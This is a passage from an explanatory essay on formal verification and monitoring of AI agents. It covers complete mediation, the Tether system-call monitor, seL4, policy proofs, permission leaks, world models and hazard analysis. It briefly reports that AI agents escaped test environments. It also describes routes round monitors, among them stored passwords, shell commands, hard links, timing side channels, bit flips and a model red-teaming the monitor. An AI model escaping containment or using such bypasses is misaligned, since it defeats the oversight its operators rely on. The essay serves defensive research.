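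Developers can also train the model to follow the monitor's rules. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy et al., 2026) describes a language for rules about the order of an agent's actions. The same rules can block a tool call before it takes effect and score the agent's behaviour during training. Training with these scores raised accuracy by 38 percentage points and compliance by 17.5 on kinds of procedure the model hadn't seen in training. The theorem covers every policy, so developers can retrain the model as often as necessary without repeating the proof.

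## Are the listed actions the only ones available?

The theorem about reference monitors covers any policy, but only if the monitor checks everything that can change the state. Security engineers call this condition **complete mediation**. James Anderson set it out in a 1972 report for the US Air Force, along with the conditions that the monitor be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse thoroughly.

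The proof covers only actions that the monitor has blocked or permitted, so it fails if even one effect can bypass the monitor.

Suppose the shop keeps its password for the payment company in a file on the machine where the refund agent runs, and the agent can open files and connect to the internet. The agent can then request refunds directly from the payment company. If it gets a third refund this way, the shop's software still shows two. The search through the sixteen-state model was correct, but the model no longer matches what can happen in the shop.

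### One tool name, many actions

Many coding agents have a tool that passes commands to a shell, a program that runs typed commands. This tool is a single entry in a list of tools, "run a command", but the 95 characters on an ordinary keyboard allow about 10^198 possible commands of 100 characters. The text of a command may not show what it does, because it can start a script. For example, "python report.py" might summarise a spreadsheet or delete it.

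An agent can take any action that the operating system permits its process (the running program) to take. A process normally has the rights of the user account it runs under, and any program it starts usually inherits them. These rights determine which files it can open, which computers it can contact and which other programs it can start. If a developer removes "delete file" from the agent's tools but leaves the shell, the agent can still delete files.

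There are far fewer kinds of effect than commands. A process can do calculations by itself, but to open a file, contact another computer or start a program, it has to make a **system call**, a request to the kernel, which is the core of the operating system. Linux has only a few hundred kinds of system call. A monitor that works at this level can cover all 10^198 commands without predicting what any of them will do.

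### Checking effects before they become permanent

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, describe a monitor of this kind for coding agents. It handles each command as follows:

1. Run the command on a disposable layer over the file system, and hold back every network request.
2. Record the system calls and translate them into 11 kinds of abstract action, such as read, copy and upload.
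3. Check these actions against a policy.
4. Release a network request only if the policy permits everything the command has done so far, and keep the file changes only if it permits the whole command.

In one example, an agent uploads a harmless status report to GitHub, copies a confidential inventory over the report, and uploads that file again. The two upload commands are identical, but Tether permits the first and blocks the second. It keeps a label for each file, and copying a file also copies its label, so the agent can't get around the block by passing the inventory through a chain of temporary files.

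System calls don't show how a program uses what it reads, so if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first. This over-approximation can cause false alarms. For example, a command that searches every file for a word also opens the confidential ones, and Tether then treats the agent as having read them.

The policy in the experiments had 24 rules. Sistla and colleagues proved seven invariants for it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. One invariant is that an agent that starts without secret data never reads any, however many actions it takes.

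These proofs concern abstract actions, and nobody has proved that Tether translates system calls into them correctly. The translation is part of the **trusted computing base**, the parts that have to work for the guarantee to hold, along with the Linux kernel, the tracing software and the network proxy. Sistla and colleagues tested the translation with randomly generated file operations, then had a language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, try to get past the monitor. At first, 40% of its attacks succeeded, partly because Tether missed hard links, which give a file a second name. The success rate fell to 0% over three versions.

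They also replayed recorded runs from two collections of coding tasks, some of which included an attack. For comparison, they gave the same runs to Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's Claude Code in which a language model judges each command.

| Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 74 of 1,590 |
| Auto Mode | 315 of 344 | 155 of 1,590 |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 307 of 344 | 55 of 1,590 |

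The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether could trace every action. Sistla and colleagues left out runs that used databases or background programs, as well as attacks that consist entirely of content, such as a malicious change to code that the agent is allowed to edit. By their count, 28% of the runs in one collection and 22% in the other require someone to judge content. They also refined the policy on runs from these collections, so false alarms could be more common on new tasks.

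For a safety argument, how Tether handles actions it can't trace matters more than its score. Complete mediation allows a monitor to block actions it can't interpret, but not to ignore them. Some Linux mechanisms move data without the usual read and write calls, and Tether blocks them completely. A stricter version of the policy also blocks databases and background programs completely.

### How far to trust the kernel

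A monitor that relies on system calls also relies on the kernel. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, and one mistake could let a process act without permission. The seL4 kernel is much smaller because it leaves most of the usual kernel work, such as managing files, to ordinary programs. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), seL4 has 8,700 lines of C, and formally verifying it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

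That proof, which researchers in Australia completed in 2009, shows that the C code can do only what the kernel's specification allows. Later proofs showed that the kernel stops programs from changing or reading data without permission and, for some processors, that the compiled machine code matches the C code. In seL4, a permission is a **capability**, a token that the kernel stores and that programs can't forge. If an agent's process holds only a capability for sending requests to the monitor, it has no other way to affect the rest of the machine.

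The proofs assume that the processor works as described, that the start-up code and some hand-written machine-level code are correct, and that no device bypasses the kernel to write to memory. They also assume that whoever set up the system gave each program the right capabilities. Because seL4 does so little, the monitor, the file system and the network software are separate programs that need their own evidence.

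### Checking whether a new policy permits more

Agents on long jobs often need new permissions, and someone has to check that each change grants no more than intended. NVIDIA's OpenShell runs each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited permissions. A supervisor outside the sandbox checks the agent's outgoing requests. It can let the agent read data through a web service but not change it, and it keeps the real passwords out of the agent's reach.

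OpenShell also includes a policy prover. Watson (2026), in *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents*, describes how it turns a policy into a logical formula that a solver can examine, a method Amazon had already used for permissions in its cloud services. To find out whether a new policy permits anything that the old one forbids, we can ask the solver for a request r that satisfies:

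New(r) and not Old(r)

Say the old policy lets an agent read anything in the shop's GitHub account, and the new one also lets it write to web addresses that start with "/repos/shop". The solver might return a request to write to "/repos/shop-payroll", which the rule's author had forgotten about. If the solver instead proves that the new policy allows no request the old one blocked, that proof covers every possible request.

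In November 2026, Raman announced in *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* that OpenShell would adopt Cedar, an existing language for writing permissions. One reason was that comparing Cedar policies is **decidable**, meaning that some method always gives the right answer in finite time.

The answer is only as accurate as the description of what the rules control. For example, a sandbox might permit only read requests to GitHub's web interface, while the program git sends its changes to the same site through a different protocol. If the supervisor doesn't apply the rule to that protocol and the agent's password allows changes, the agent can write to an account that the rules were meant to make read-only. A useful query therefore has to include the passwords and installed programs as well as the rules. The query also considers only one request at a time. As Sistla and colleagues point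 out, OpenShell doesn't track where data has been, so it couldn't distinguish the two uploads in the inventory example.

### When programs can pass on permissions

Predicting how permissions will change is much harder than comparing two fixed policies. Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman studied this problem in 1976 by modeling permissions as a table with a row for each program, a column for each file or program, and a list of rights in each cell. A command checks that certain rights are present and then makes one or more changes, each of which adds or removes a right or creates or deletes a program or file. A right **leaks** if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell that didn't have it before.

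An agent that can start helper agents fits this model. If one command lets it create a helper and another lets it share its rights with helpers, its right to read customer files can leak to a program that nobody listed.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no method can decide, for every such system, whether a given right can leak. Their proof uses the table to simulate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. Each program stands for one square of the machine's tape. A right that the program has over itself stands for the symbol on that square, and another right links it to the next square. A command carries out one step of the machine by checking some rights and replacing them with others, and it creates a new program when the machine needs more tape. One right appears only if the machine stops. A method that could always predict whether this right will leak would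 solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The question is decidable for more restricted systems:

- **Nothing new can appear.** With three programs, one file and two kinds of right, the table has 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 yes-or-no entries and so about 17 million possible states, which a model checker can search.
- **Each command makes only one elementary change.** The shortest leak then needs at most one new program, so a search can end.
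- **Rights spread only in a few fixed ways.** In the take-grant model, a program can take rights from another or grant its own only if it has a specific right to do so. A computer can settle the question in time proportional to the size of the system, even if programs can create others. An early formal model of seL4's permissions was of this type.

A developer whose agents can create other agents should therefore choose one of these restricted designs if possible. Otherwise, the developer can prove an invariant for the particular system, as Sistla and colleagues did for their policy, even though the agent can create any number of files.

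### Machine-written proofs about ordinary software

The monitor and the libraries it uses are ordinary software, and proving most software correct used to take far too much work. The seL4 microkernel, for example, needed 23 lines of proof for every line of code. In 2026, language models reduced the work enough to make such proofs practical.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests widely used software on huge numbers of generated inputs. The tests run each library through small programs called entry points, and the proofs cover 239 of these. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's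 No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a failed internal check or a memory-safety error (using memory it shouldn't). There are more than 10^150,000,000 such inputs, so testing could cover only a tiny fraction of them.

The proofs in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) are, in total, 900 times as long as the original seL4 proof. Nobody has to read them all, because a small, separate program rejects any invalid proof (Kleppmann, 2025, *Prediction*). People still have to read what the proofs assume and conclude.

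The no-crash proofs assume a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and with a different version of the standard C library. Most users therefore run machine code that the proofs don't cover.

Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, shows how much harder x86 can be to verify. A routine that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions in RISC-V, but 316 in the x86 version that Leip's team had to cover. The team proved a security property for complete runs of one x86 program. The proof assumes that the program runs on a specific processor, that Linux never refuses its requests for memory, and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. It also allows the program to crash while starting up.

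For the refund agent, a no-crash proof would support the premise that the language model can't alter the monitor. The model writes the text of each request, and if the library that reads this text had a memory error, a carefully chosen request might overwrite the refund count. But the proof would still hold if the library misread a £10 refund as £1,000 without crashing.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code can prove more than the absence of crashes. In *AlphaProof Code* (November 2026), Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues report using it on libsignal, the library behind the encrypted messaging app Signal. They proved, among other things, that an attacker who steals someone's current keys can't use them to read earlier messages, and that a conversation can become secure again after such a theft.

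In AlphaProof Code, one AI agent writes the specification under human guidance, and others write the proofs on their own. The system accepts a proof only if Lean confirms that it establishes the approved specification. The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which describe the required properties and the behaviour of an ARM processor. Those lines are 0.4% of the total but about three times as long as seL4's C code, and an error in them could make the result meaningless.

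The result also doesn't cover the whole app. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the proof concerns a test program for one-to-one messages, not all of libsignal. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists group chats, the phone apps and key generation among the parts left out.

Both projects worked on machine code, so they didn't have to trust the compiler that produced it. Another option is to use a compiler that comes with a correctness proof. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents ported one such compiler, CompCert, to Lean in six weeks. The Lean version's guarantee still depends on unverified programs that prepare the source code and assemble the final result, and on the software that runs Lean.

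Developers have also started to apply these methods to the software that surrounds language models. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal version of Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs but stress that it doesn't establish that the toolkit is correct, because a proof covers only its own model and specification.

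None of these proofs covers the behaviour of the language model inside the software. Signal can securely deliver a false message, and a model can give customers bad advice even if the refund monitor is flawless. A permitted email can also persuade an employee to pay a refund by hand, which does not show up in any system call.

### Timing, hardware faults and settings

Some effects, such as timing, bypass a monitor because the mathematical model has no variable for them. Two programs that share a processor can slow each other down, so a program that knows a secret could signal it to the other by being busy or idle. At one bit per second, a 256-bit key would take just over four minutes to send. The seL4 proofs don't cover timing, and the Signal proofs exclude **side channels**, which are leaks through physical effects such as timing or power use. If the two programs run on separate machines,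 they no longer share a processor, but they may still share a network.

Hardware faults can change the state without any action. A computer stores the number 2 as the binary digits 10. If a fault flips the first digit, the refund count drops from 2 to 0, and the monitor permits two more refunds. Programs can also cause such faults. In 2014, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel showed that repeatedly reading the same parts of some memory chips can flip nearby bits. Error-correcting memory makes this less likely, but it can't correct every combination of flipped bits.

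Ordinary configuration errors can make actions available that the list omits. An operator might load last month's policy, leave a password where the agent can read it, or connect a test machine to the internet by mistake. The proof would still be valid, but it would not describe the deployed system. The operator therefore needs a separate check that the deployed policy, passwords and connections match those the proof assumes.

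In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems, as Reuters reported in December. The agents could evidently do things the environments were supposed to prevent, so even a leading AI developer needs to support its claim to have blocked every way out with separate evidence.

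## Do the listed actions and forbidden states match what happens in the world?

Suppose the shop has closed every route around its monitor, so that every refund is checked. The refund agent can still pay a thief. Its software confirms a customer's identity by asking for an order number and a postcode, and a discarded parcel label shows both. If an impostor enters them, the software sets the "verified" flag and the agent pays up to two refunds into the impostor's account.

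The proof about the agent is still correct. It shows that no refund goes out while the flag is off, and here the flag was on. But the shop wanted to pay only real customers, and nothing in the model distinguishes a real customer from an impostor.

### Putting the impostor into the model

We can add the missing fact by recording in each state whether the caller is genuine, which doubles the model from 16 states to 32. The search now starts from two states, one with a genuine caller and one with an impostor, and reaches 16 of the 32. Four of these are bad because an impostor has received one or two refunds, with or without an escalation. The shortest path to a bad state takes two actions, verify and then refund.

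The more accurate model has no safety proof, and it shouldn't have one. Tightening the monitor's rules about the flag won't help, because the monitor can see the flag but not the caller. The shop could get its proof back by falsely assuming that impostors never pass the identity check.

A better repair is to let the software send refunds only to the card that paid for the order, so an impostor who passes the check gains nothing. The proof then relies on the shop's own payment records being right, which is easier to defend than relying on a postcode.

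If no such repair exists, the shop can still estimate the risk. For example, if 100,000 people a year ask for refunds, 2% of them are impostors, and the check wrongly passes one impostor in 1,000, about two impostors a year get paid. This figure is useful, but it comes from measurement and will be wrong as soon as thieves learn that a parcel label is enough to pass the check.

### An action that hides the order of events

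A model can also omit the order of events. The original search detected early refunds in U1, the state with one refund and no verification. Suppose a programmer adds a "quick refund" tool, which pays immediately and checks the customer's documents afterwards. The model represents this as a single action from U0 to V1.

The search never visits U1, and V1 counts as a good state. V1 records that the agent has verified the customer and paid once, but not which it did first. The model also leaves out the case where the documents turn out to be forged after the money has been paid.

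The modeller can split the tool into two actions, pay and then check, or add a variable that records whether any refund went out before verification. With either change, the search finds the violation after one action. But someone has to notice that the tool pays before it checks, which isn't apparent from its name or its entry in the model.

### What "send message" does

A refund changes a few values in the shop's records, so one line of a model can describe it. "Send message" also has an exact effect in the software, sending a text to an address, but the effects the shop cares about come later and depend on the text and on what the reader does.

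Suppose a message goes to a colleague in accounts who can pay refunds by hand. A cautious modeller treats this colleague like the language model and assumes they might do anything the accounts software permits, whatever the message says. The search then reaches a bad state, because the colleague can pay a third refund. The shop can fix this by limiting the total number of refunds on each order, whoever pays them, so that no message can lead to a third.

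The same approach works when the reader is another agent. Suppose the refund agent can write to a warehouse agent that sends out replacement goods. If the refund agent has 8 reachable states and the warehouse agent has 50, the pair has at most 400 combined states, and a search can cover every reply either might give. The pair needs its own check because separate checks can both succeed while the combination fails. For example, if the shop allows a customer a refund or a replacement but not both, the forbidden state is one where the customer has received both, and neither agent's own model contains it.

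Other messages cause harm without any further action by a computer. If a customer asks whether a face cream contains nut oil and the agent wrongly answers no, the harm happens at the customer's home, where the shop can't monitor it. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson points out that a chatbot's developer can't know in advance what the recipient will do with a reply. The recipient might post it on social media, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so it isn't clear whose mind the developer would have to model. The forbidden state is also hard to define, because even a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

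### Too much detail or too little

To predict how the colleague in accounts will react to a message, a model would have to include what he knows, how busy he is, whether he trusts the agent, and much else. Even if 30 yes-or-no facts were enough, they would expand the sixteen-state model to about 17 billion states, and the possible wordings of the message would add far more. A symbolic checker might handle that many states, but nobody can supply the rules that determine his decision from the message and his state of mind.

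If the modeller leaves all this out, the state gains only one value, "message sent". The search finishes almost immediately and finds nothing wrong, because no state in the model describes a harmed customer.

Over-approximation would normally solve this problem by letting "message sent" lead to every consequence a message could have. For messages to people, those consequences nearly always include something bad, so the monitor would have to block every message. A developer who wants the agent to write to customers has to make a narrower claim, such as that the agent never sends one customer's address to another, and find other evidence about what readers do.

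### Can language models write the formal statements?

Even when the software has all the relevant facts, someone has to turn what the shop wants into formal statements. Language models now do some of this work, and the best-known test of how well they do it is a planning benchmark. A planner is a program that takes a task written in a formal language called PDDL and searches for a sequence of actions leading from a start to a goal.

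*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested how well models translate descriptions of simple tasks into PDDL. In one task, three blocks stand in two towers, and the goal is to turn each tower upside down. The researchers accepted any answer equivalent to a correct version. GPT-4o, then a leading model, produced valid syntax in 96.1% of cases and a solvable problem in 94.4%, but only 24.8% of its answers described the right task. The best result, from a smaller model with extra training on such tasks, was 34.2%. In most cases, therefore, a planner could have returned a valid plan for the wrong problem.

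Many of the errors were trivial. The models declared types for the objects, such as "ball" or "room", although the supplied definitions didn't allow types. They probably did this because typed versions of these puzzles are common in their training data.

These figures are now out of date, although Dantas and colleagues still relied on them in 2026 when they called specification the bottleneck for safe agents. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, tested newer models on about 60 tasks per setting and allowed each up to two rounds of corrections. They also tested harder tasks involving quantities or durations. The ranges in the table show results with and without a worked example in the prompt.

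| Model | Planetarium tasks correct | Harder tasks: answer accepted | Harder tasks: answer matches reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 27–42% | 50–73% | 0–7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93–98% | 97–98% | 7–13% |
| Opus 4.7 | 100% | 93–100% | 22–25% |

"Accepted" means that a planner solved the problem, a second program confirmed the plan, and a language model judged the translation faithful. In the last column, a correct answer fails if it differs from the reference in anything but names, so the share of correct answers on the harder tasks is unknown. The language model's verdicts can't establish that share either, because Rosa and colleagues checked 24 of them by hand and agreed with only 13.

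These tests are easier than the shop's problem in two ways. The descriptions are already close to formal language, with sentences such as "b1 is on the table". The models also received the file that defines what each action does, so they had to state only the start, the goal and sometimes a quantity to minimise. The shop's mistake was in an action definition, the one for "verify", which is a part these tests did not ask the models to write.

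### When a valid proof misleads

In ordinary software, a wrong specification can pass every formal check. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that language models had written along with their contracts. A contract states what inputs a program accepts and what it guarantees about its output. One program had to return a shortest list from a collection of lists. Its contract required the answer to have the right length, but not to come from the collection. For a collection containing [1, 2] and [3], the contract would allow the answer [9]. The verifier accepted the program because the program satisfied its contract.

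The study covered 13,716 attempts at 762 tasks. Of the attempts that the verifier accepted, only 42.3% passed three further checks without a warning. These checks looked for contracts that were empty of content, tested the contracts on sample inputs and outputs, and compared them with a reference contract. The 42.3% figure is probably too low, because the comparison raised a warning whenever the verifier couldn't prove two contracts equivalent, even if they were. The tests on sample inputs and outputs give firmer evidence, and they rejected 23.6% of the accepted attempts.

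The references had faults too. Wang and colleagues reviewed 61 that looked suspicious and found probable defects in 36. After they repaired one reference, 10 of the 11 attempts that had failed against it were equivalent to the corrected version.

A statement can also be true because its assumptions are impossible. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, give the example of a program that had to formalise the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The program added the condition that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, so no case can make the statement false, and a proof checker accepts it. A rule for the refund agent about customers who are both verified and unverified would hold for the same reason.

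The description of the system can be wrong even when the rule is right. Researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a widely used database. According to Tolmach and Klaus, Claude returned essentially a model from the appendix of the paper that introduced Etcd's underlying protocol. It passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. In the same benchmark, formal models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the real program.

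Each of these failures ends with the same message from the checker as a sound proof does. The message may also persuade a developer to stop testing, and tests are what would reveal the fault. Some checks on the specification itself are cheap:

- A solver can test whether the assumptions can all hold at once.
- The developer can run the specification on cases with known answers, as *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) does.
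- The developer can run the model and the real program on the same inputs and compare the results.
- The developer can plant a fault, such as deleting the verification check, and confirm that the proof then fails.

None of these would have exposed the impostor, because the shop's program and its model agree perfectly about the flag.

### The case for modelling the world

Some researchers want to extend proofs from software to its effects on people and the physical world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the best-known plan. It defines a **guaranteed safe** system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components: a world model, which describes how the AI's outputs affect the world; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which shows that the AI meets the specification according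 to the world model. The paper also ranks possible versions of each component by how much safety they would give.

| Component | Weak version | Stronger version | Strongest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | None, because the proof covers every possible world |
| Specification | Human judges' intuitions | Hand-written rules for a few properties | Everything people want, in every context |
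| Verifier | Improvised tests | Tests with a known limit on what they have missed | A proof short enough for people to read |

About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, while modern bridges fail at a rate below 0.4% per decade. Dalrymple and colleagues credit the improvement to better theory. They think tests alone can't give similar confidence in a powerful AI system, because the system may behave differently once in use, or an attacker may find an input the testers missed.

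A proof about outputs isn't enough either, since the same output can be harmless in one situation and deadly in another. The authors therefore require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to over-approximate those effects where possible. They suggest several ways to build one:

- Engineers write the model by hand, as they already do for aircraft controllers.
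- Language models write programs that describe the relevant part of the world, and human experts audit them.
- A learning system keeps many candidate models and weighs them by how well each fits the data, so that the guarantee reflects what nobody knows yet.
- Researchers prove that a simplified model includes everything that the laws of physics allow.
- The model gives each person a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier checks all of them.

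A single system could mix these methods, with a precise model of its sensors and a much looser one of the people around it.

The authors also have an answer to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. The guarantee can include the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with a probability of at least:

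(1 − ε)^n

With an error rate ε of one in 1,000, this guarantees only a 37% probability of safety over 1,000 steps. To reach 99%, ε would have to be about one in 100,000. The formula allows for an imperfect model, but someone still has to show that ε is that small, and a proof within the model can't show this.

They add that an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably only if the world is predictable enough to model. This reply is weaker than it seems, because a dangerous AI needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while the verifier has to cover every plan the AI might try. Over-approximation narrows this difference but makes the proof harder to complete.

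Their third reply is more convincing. Every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and building a world model at least means writing them down, so that regulators and outside experts can challenge them. In the shop, if someone had written down the assumption that "only the customer knows the order number", the first person to read it would probably have rejected it.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that the specification is hard to write. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, a verifier would need a very detailed model of the world, because the harm depends on facts about the user's life. A rule against advice that the chatbot itself believes to be harmful avoids that problem but requires extracting the chatbot's beliefs. A measurable stand-in for harm may work in normal conditions and fail when a capable system optimises against it.

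One proposal is to specify the whole system instead of each part. For example, engineers can require a self-driving car to keep its distance from people without defining what a pedestrian looks like. A proof that the car does this still needs evidence about how often its cameras miss someone.

In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Tegmark argues that the law should ban artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, as it bans the sale of medicines without them. He describes a program that examined a neural network trained to add numbers and rewrote it as ordinary code, which his team then proved correct for all numbers. Addition has an exact definition and no effects on the outside world, so the example supports the verifier but doesn't test the world model or the specification.

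### What the critics dispute

Dickson accepts that proofs about software are valuable but argues that they won't become strong guarantees about physical outcomes in the near future. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that its onboard software would not fail because of certain internal faults. The proof didn't cover the landing or a short circuit in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

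Biology is harder still to model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a system that would verify whether the risk from making a given DNA sequence stays below a set limit. Dickson replies that a precise prediction would require simulating a virus inside a human body for years. In 2022, the leading simulation of a cell covered 20 minutes of one unusually simple cell's life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need accurate starting data. Google researchers spent years mapping one-millionth of a human brain, and the mapping produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

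Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another talk published by FAR.AI. He compares the biological part of the plan to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He welcomes formally verified software but doesn't think it can replace work on the safety of AI itself.

A reader's reply to Dickson's essay calls the DNA argument a straw man, because Dalrymple and colleagues also make a much simpler proposal, a synthesis machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. Their paper does contain both proposals. A machine that compares each order with a list of forbidden sequences needs no model of the human body. Engineers could prove that it never makes anything on the list, provided that nobody tampers with the hardware. But the proof wouldn't cover a dangerous sequence that nobody has listed, and predicting whether a new sequence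 is dangerous does require a model of the human body.

Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that a proof describes the machine they are buying and not a slightly different one with a hidden defect. Someone using a chatbot on a distant server can't inspect anything. Dalrymple and colleagues hope to solve part of this problem with hardware that erases its secret keys when someone interferes with it. That would reveal tampering, but not a part that already differed from its description when it left the factory.

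Dalrymple and colleagues predicted that AI would take over much of the work of writing proofs, and since 2024 the machine-written proofs about open-source libraries have shown that it can. Dickson agreed that AI would help with proofs but doubted that it would soon do the same for models and specifications. The evidence on models and specifications is mixed. The best AI models now translate simple planning tasks almost perfectly, but descriptions of real programs have often been wrong, and nobody has built the kind of world model needed to judge an arbitrary message or DNA sequence.

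### What happened to Safeguarded AI

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. Dalrymple designed it and was its first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to build AI systems with mathematical guarantees about their effects, for uses such as balancing a power grid. Success was meant to persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

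ARIA has changed this plan twice. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) announced that the programme would not fund a special team to train AI for the work, because Dalrymple now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary skills. ARIA moved the £18 million to software tools for modelling and proof. It later cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page explains that the agency had hoped to show a safer way to deploy AI than open access to a general chatbot, but rapid progress had disproved the assumption that companies might keep high-risk AI from the public.

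Nora Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, published a new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she also gives a political reason for the change, saying that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

The change of plan moves the programme towards problems where the gap between model and world is smallest. The rules of a processor or a network protocol are written down, and engineers can test a model against the real thing in seconds. The change doesn't show that the critics were right, because none of the reasons for it is that world models proved impossible. The earlier projects on physical systems are continuing to their planned end. In one of them, a team interviewed more than 80 people who work in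 pharmaceutical supply chains before building mathematical models of how medicines reach patients.

Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to understand and audit. The programme is therefore funding tools that show reviewers hidden assumptions and unexpected consequences of a rule. Another of its goals is software that compares a running system's observations with its world model and raises an alarm when they don't match. Ammann lists Dickson's question about matching a proof to the actual machine as unsolved. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

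## Can every route to serious harm be listed?

The search found the impostor with the parcel label only after someone had thought of him and added him to the shop's model. The same problem is far larger for an AI system that can do more than pay refunds. Its developers must first list the **hazards** (conditions that could lead to harm) and the routes by which each harm could happen. They can then argue that every route is blocked or very unlikely, but the argument fails if the list omits a route that matters.

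### How safety engineers search for hazards

Safety engineers break a system into pieces and ask the same questions about each piece. Three methods are common:

- **Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA)** dates from the 1940s, when the US military introduced it. Engineers list every part of a system, every way each part can fail, and what happens next.
- A **hazard and operability study (HAZOP)** examines what flows through the system. The British chemical company ICI developed it in the 1960s. A team applies guide words such as "no", "more", "reverse" and "other than" to each flow. For a pipe in a chemical plant, "reverse" prompts the team to ask what would happen if the liquid ran backwards.
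- **System-theoretic process analysis (STPA)**, which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT in the 2000s, examines commands. Analysts ask when it would be dangerous to give a command, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or too late. They then look for reasons why the controller might do so, such as a false belief about the situation.

Each method leads to different questions about the refund agent.

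| Method | What the team goes through | Example question | Hazard it could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Parts and their failures | What if the refund count resets to zero after a power cut? | A customer gets extra refunds |
| HAZOP | Flows and deviations | What if money goes to an account "other than" the customer's? | The wrong person gets paid |
| STPA | Commands and situations | When is "pay refund" harmful even if all the software works? | An impostor passes the identity check |

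A team using FMEA could easily miss the impostor, because no part fails. A team using STPA is more likely to find him, but only if someone on the team knows what is printed on a parcel label.

Each method gives the team a grid to fill in. A HAZOP with seven guide words and six flows has 42 boxes, and anyone can confirm that none is empty. But a full grid doesn't show that the answers are complete or that the team included every flow.

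### What one team misses

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review concluded in 2009 that the safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway.

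*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) cites this review when it proposes that outside experts write a "risk case" against each advanced AI system. Regulators would read it alongside the developer's safety case, as a court hears both sides. Feakins and colleagues reply that authorities such as the UK Ministry of Defence have already considered and rejected risk cases. They want developers to look for hazards from the start of a system's design, when it is still easy to change, and not only just before release.

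Outsiders sometimes find risks that insiders miss. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes an external review that discovered a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system. Someone involved in the review attributed this partly to the reviewers' mindset, since they had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

Two teams that work separately can estimate how many hazards they have both missed. Suppose one team lists 20 hazards, the other lists 15, and 10 hazards are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found about half of all hazards, there are about 30 in total. Together the teams listed 25 different hazards, so about five are still missing. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. For hazards, the estimate is probably too low, because both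 teams tend to miss hazards that are hard to think of.

### Arguing that a model is too weak to do harm

An **inability argument** claims that an AI system could not cause a catastrophe even if nobody restricted it. Clymer and colleagues set out the usual steps:

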